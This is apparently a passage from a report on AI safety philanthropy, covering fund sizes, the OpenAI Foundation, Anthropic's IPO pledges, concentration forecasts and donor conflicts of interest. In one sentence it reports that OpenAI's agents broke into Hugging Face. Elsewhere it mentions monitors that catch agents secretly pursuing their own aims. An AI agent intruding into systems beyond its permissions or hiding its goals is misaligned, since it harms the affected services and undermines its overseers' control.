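A government's research budget doesn't depend on any one company's share price, an advantage few philanthropists can offer. Schmidt's fortune comes largely from Google, and he took part in Anthropic's first funding round, so a fall in technology shares could hurt Schmidt Sciences and Good Ventures at the same time. The Alignment Project is only partly protected from such a fall, because an AI company supplied at least a fifth of its funding.

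Government funding carries political risk. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its Challenge Fund opened the next month with a focus on security. The February 2026 press release presented alignment research largely as a way to build public trust so that people would adopt AI more quickly. If ministers came to see safety research as an obstacle to adoption, they would have less reason to pay for it. The promised second round disappeared within six months, even without an open change of policy.

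Even an unreliable funder can make a grantee safer if it tends to stop giving at different times from the grantee's other funders. Suppose two funders each have a 20% chance of stopping in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 4%, but if the same crash would stop both, it is 20%. The grantee benefits only if the remaining funder is willing to pay for the same work. A university lab with grants from both the British government and Coefficient therefore has some protection, but an advocacy group doesn't, because the government wouldn't fund it.

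## Money from AI companies and the people they made rich

AI companies and their shareholders have far more money than any existing AI safety funder, and some of them have promised to give much of it away. But most of that wealth is still in company shares, and most of the promises cover many causes besides AI safety.

### The AI Safety Fund

The companies began with a small joint fund, the AI Safety Fund (AISF). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up in October 2023. Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation also contributed. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as over $10 million, which works out at a little over $3 million a year so far.

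In April 2024, the AI Safety Fund gave its first round of grants to researchers it had approached to develop ways of testing AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* said the fund would pay only for research on models already in use.

The second round drew over 100 proposals in an open call. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 winners shared more than $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Four of the winners are universities. The fund called for proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025, so a group that needed money urgently could not have relied on it.

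FAR AI also won a grant, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the fund among FAR AI's main supporters. But an average award from the fund would be about 1.5% of what FAR AI raised that year.

The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. The fund is now less independent, because an industry body manages money for testing its own members' products. Probably less than half of the money is left. The Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and its wording suggests that it is spending the fund down. OpenAI's £5.6 million for Britain's Alignment Project was larger than the fund's second round.

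### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26% of the company and can appoint its board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times article on its latest tax filing, quoted by Slashdot (2026, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*). It started that year with about $14 million and gave away about $41 million during the year.

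In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. Taylor (2026), *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, lists the safety of AI models as one of three initial areas within AI resilience, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months but had paid out only several hundred million, according to a Chinese report on the tax filing, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

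It is unclear how much of this is for AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, wrote in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. *Resilience in the age of AI* adds cybersecurity to Taylor's three areas, making four. On 1 November Manifund reported that the foundation still hadn't published a list of these grants, so there is no confirmed total for model safety. An even split across the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, slightly less than SFF gave in 2025.

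The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about its other programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 community groups that would share $50 million.

A shortage of staff may explain part of the delay. The OpenAI Foundation advertised for a founding grantmaker (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*) to investigate grants and recommend them to the board, and the post was still open on 1 November. Until someone fills the post, AI safety groups will struggle to get the foundation's attention, because it has no application process for them. The foundation did add an experienced safety researcher, Paul Christiano, to its board in September.

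The OpenAI Foundation could easily replace Coefficient Giving as the main funder of even a large AI safety group, but some groups could not comfortably take its money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described how OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If the foundation provided most of Redwood's funding, Redwood would depend on the controlling owner of the company it was investigating.

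### Anthropic's founders, staff and benefit fund

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial share price. Earlier in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a valuation of $380 billion. The estimate roughly tripled because the company's valuation rose, and it could fall just as quickly. The pledges aren't legally binding and aren't reserved for AI safety.

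Anthropic also has about 5,300 employees, many of whom are likely to become millionaires. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and for some early employees it gave three dollars for every dollar they donated. Olson reported that roughly half the staff take part in matching.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the stock market listing will have little effect on grants in 2026. Some already had cash, because in February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

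The third source is Anthropic itself, which plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund would be worth $75 billion at the initial valuation. It will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so its grantees would depend on Anthropic more directly than if they took money from its staff. Anthropic has suggested using the fund to address AI's effects on jobs, and has said that much of its public-benefit work, including AI safety research, will continue inside the company. Outside safety groups may therefore not receive much of the $75 billion.

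The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but individual employees can still pay for political work that a charitable foundation can't. Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from Anthropic staff to the campaigns of four politicians. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. For political work, Anthropic money is an alternative to money from other wealthy individuals.

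Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Even a small part of that would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If Anthropic's co-founders gave their $112 billion evenly over ten years and put a tenth of it into AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026. The co-founders have not promised any such share to AI safety.

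### What the 2026 forecasts show

The Manifund bulletin forecast 2026 funding in mid-year and had revised its figures by November. The shares and effective numbers in this table use a separate forecast for each funder, including the smaller funders grouped in the "All others" row.

| Funder | First forecast ($ million) | November forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 1,000 |
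| Longview Philanthropy | 350 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| SFF | 30 | 64 |
| All others | 63 | 138 |
| Total | 1,793 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 56% | 54% |
| Effective number of funders | 2.7 | 3.0 |

In both forecasts, AI safety funding would be much less concentrated than in 2025, when Coefficient's share was 72% and the effective number of funders was 1.85. But most of the improvement comes from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, whose figures are among the least certain. Without those two funders, the first forecast would put Coefficient's share at 84% and the effective number at 1.4. The November forecast would put them at 71% and 1.9, almost the same as in 2025.

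Longview's first figure is double the increase in its website's running total over the first half of the year. The later figure is a target from recruitment material that Longview has since removed. The website total had already risen by $177 million by June, so $200 million could prove too low. However, that total may include Longview's funding for work on nuclear weapons.

The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on its $130 million of resilience grants and its plans to spend $1 billion on all causes. If only the $33 million from an even split counts as AI safety, Coefficient's share rises to 61% and the effective number of funders falls to 2.5.

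SFF's increase also diversifies funding less than it appears to, because $29.0 million of its 2026 money came from Moskovitz. Adding that sum to Coefficient's total raises the largest funder's share from 54% to 56%.

The Astralis Foundation is a clearer gain because it pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It mostly funds work in Europe and Asia. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August and aimed for $100 million by the end of the year. Astralis is missing from the 2025 figures even though it had already deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months, which makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was.

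### Many funders, the same shares

Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A, an early round of investment (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) took part. Four of the main philanthropic sources of AI safety money therefore invested in the same company.

It is unclear how many Anthropic shares Tallinn, Schmidt and Macroscopic still own. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna told the New York Times that the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the non-profit. The transfer reduces their conflict of interest, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would still leave less money for charity.

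Coefficient has a similar policy for its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants can't affect the value of its own assets.

The funders connected to the four Series A investors account for 64% of the November forecast. Adding the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is in OpenAI shares, brings the total to 77%. The equivalent figure for 2025 was about 85%, so this kind of shared exposure may have fallen a little. But Longview's donors may also own AI shares, and an extra $1.1 billion a year from Anthropic's co-founders would raise the figure to about 86%.

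Despite these percentages, a fall in AI shares wouldn't necessarily wipe out most of the field's funding. Moskovitz, for example, made his fortune at Facebook and could keep giving if Anthropic failed. Donors can also protect grantees by selling shares early and setting the cash aside. Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, told Transformer that grantees wouldn't have to return gifts from legitimately earned shares even if the whole industry collapsed, whereas some had to return money from FTX. A fall in AI shares is therefore a bigger threat to future grants than to money charities already hold.

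Stan argues that outside scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If so, a crash could cut its funding just as the companies came under pressure to spend less on safety.

### Will donors with AI shares fund the companies' critics?

Donors who own AI shares have a financial reason to avoid funding groups that want AI companies stopped or tightly restrained. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that little Anthropic money would reach PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. That motive is hard to establish, because Coefficient's staff might simply think her approach won't work.

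Donors from Anthropic might pass over such groups even if they never thought about the share price. People who believe that nobody should build advanced AI rarely take jobs at a company building it. Its staff will tend to favour research and testing that can proceed alongside development, and to donate accordingly.

Owning shares in Anthropic evidently hasn't stopped Tallinn from funding restraints on the industry. He led the company's Series A, but his priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws, off-switches and committees that can veto AI development. However, he was already giving to AI safety before Anthropic existed, so its newly rich employees may not give the way he does.

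Some charities restrict what they accept from AI companies and the people who work there. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It said it has usually been stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and Astralis refuse money from leading AI companies and, currently, from their staff. The Future of Life Institute also rejects corporate money from the industry.

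Other groups have looser rules or no public ones. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on conflicts of interest over donations from AI company staff. Clear rules matter because Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviews.

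METR's rules protect its independence, but they don't help PauseAI get money. A watchdog that turns down AI money also has fewer alternatives to Coefficient. The groups with the strongest reasons to stay independent of AI companies may therefore gain the least from the companies' wealth.

### Who will advise the new donors?

Many new donors will have little time to choose grants, and Coefficient is an obvious place to ask for help. It seeks donors who can give more than $250,000 a year and says it already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. In October 2026 it appointed a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists. It also has personal links to Anthropic through Karnofsky, a Coefficient co-founder who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

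Berger has played down the risk that Coefficient will control the new money. In July 2026 he said there was plenty of room for other organisations and that he didn't expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role", Pollard reported. He was making a prediction, and Coefficient hasn't set a limit on how much money it will advise on. It could also influence more than half of AI safety funding without being overwhelmingly dominant.

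Donors have other options. Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving over $100,000. Astralis won't take money from Anthropic staff, so it can't advise them on donations to its own fund. SFF and the new grant fund Lightcone Commons use outside evaluators. Still, *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure*, a forum post about shared tools for donors and applicants, predicted that established funders such as Coefficient, Longview and SFF would absorb much of the new money.

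The choice of adviser could matter as much as the amount given. If Anthropic's co-founders added $1.1 billion a year to the November forecast and chose grants independently of Coefficient, Coefficient's share would fall from 54% to about 34%. If they instead followed its recommendations for all of that money, its staff would guide about 71% of the total, nearly the same share as in 2025.

Even in the second case, grantees would be safer in one respect, because the co-founders could keep supporting them if Good Ventures stopped giving. But a group that Coefficient's staff had rejected would still need a donor willing to ignore their advice.
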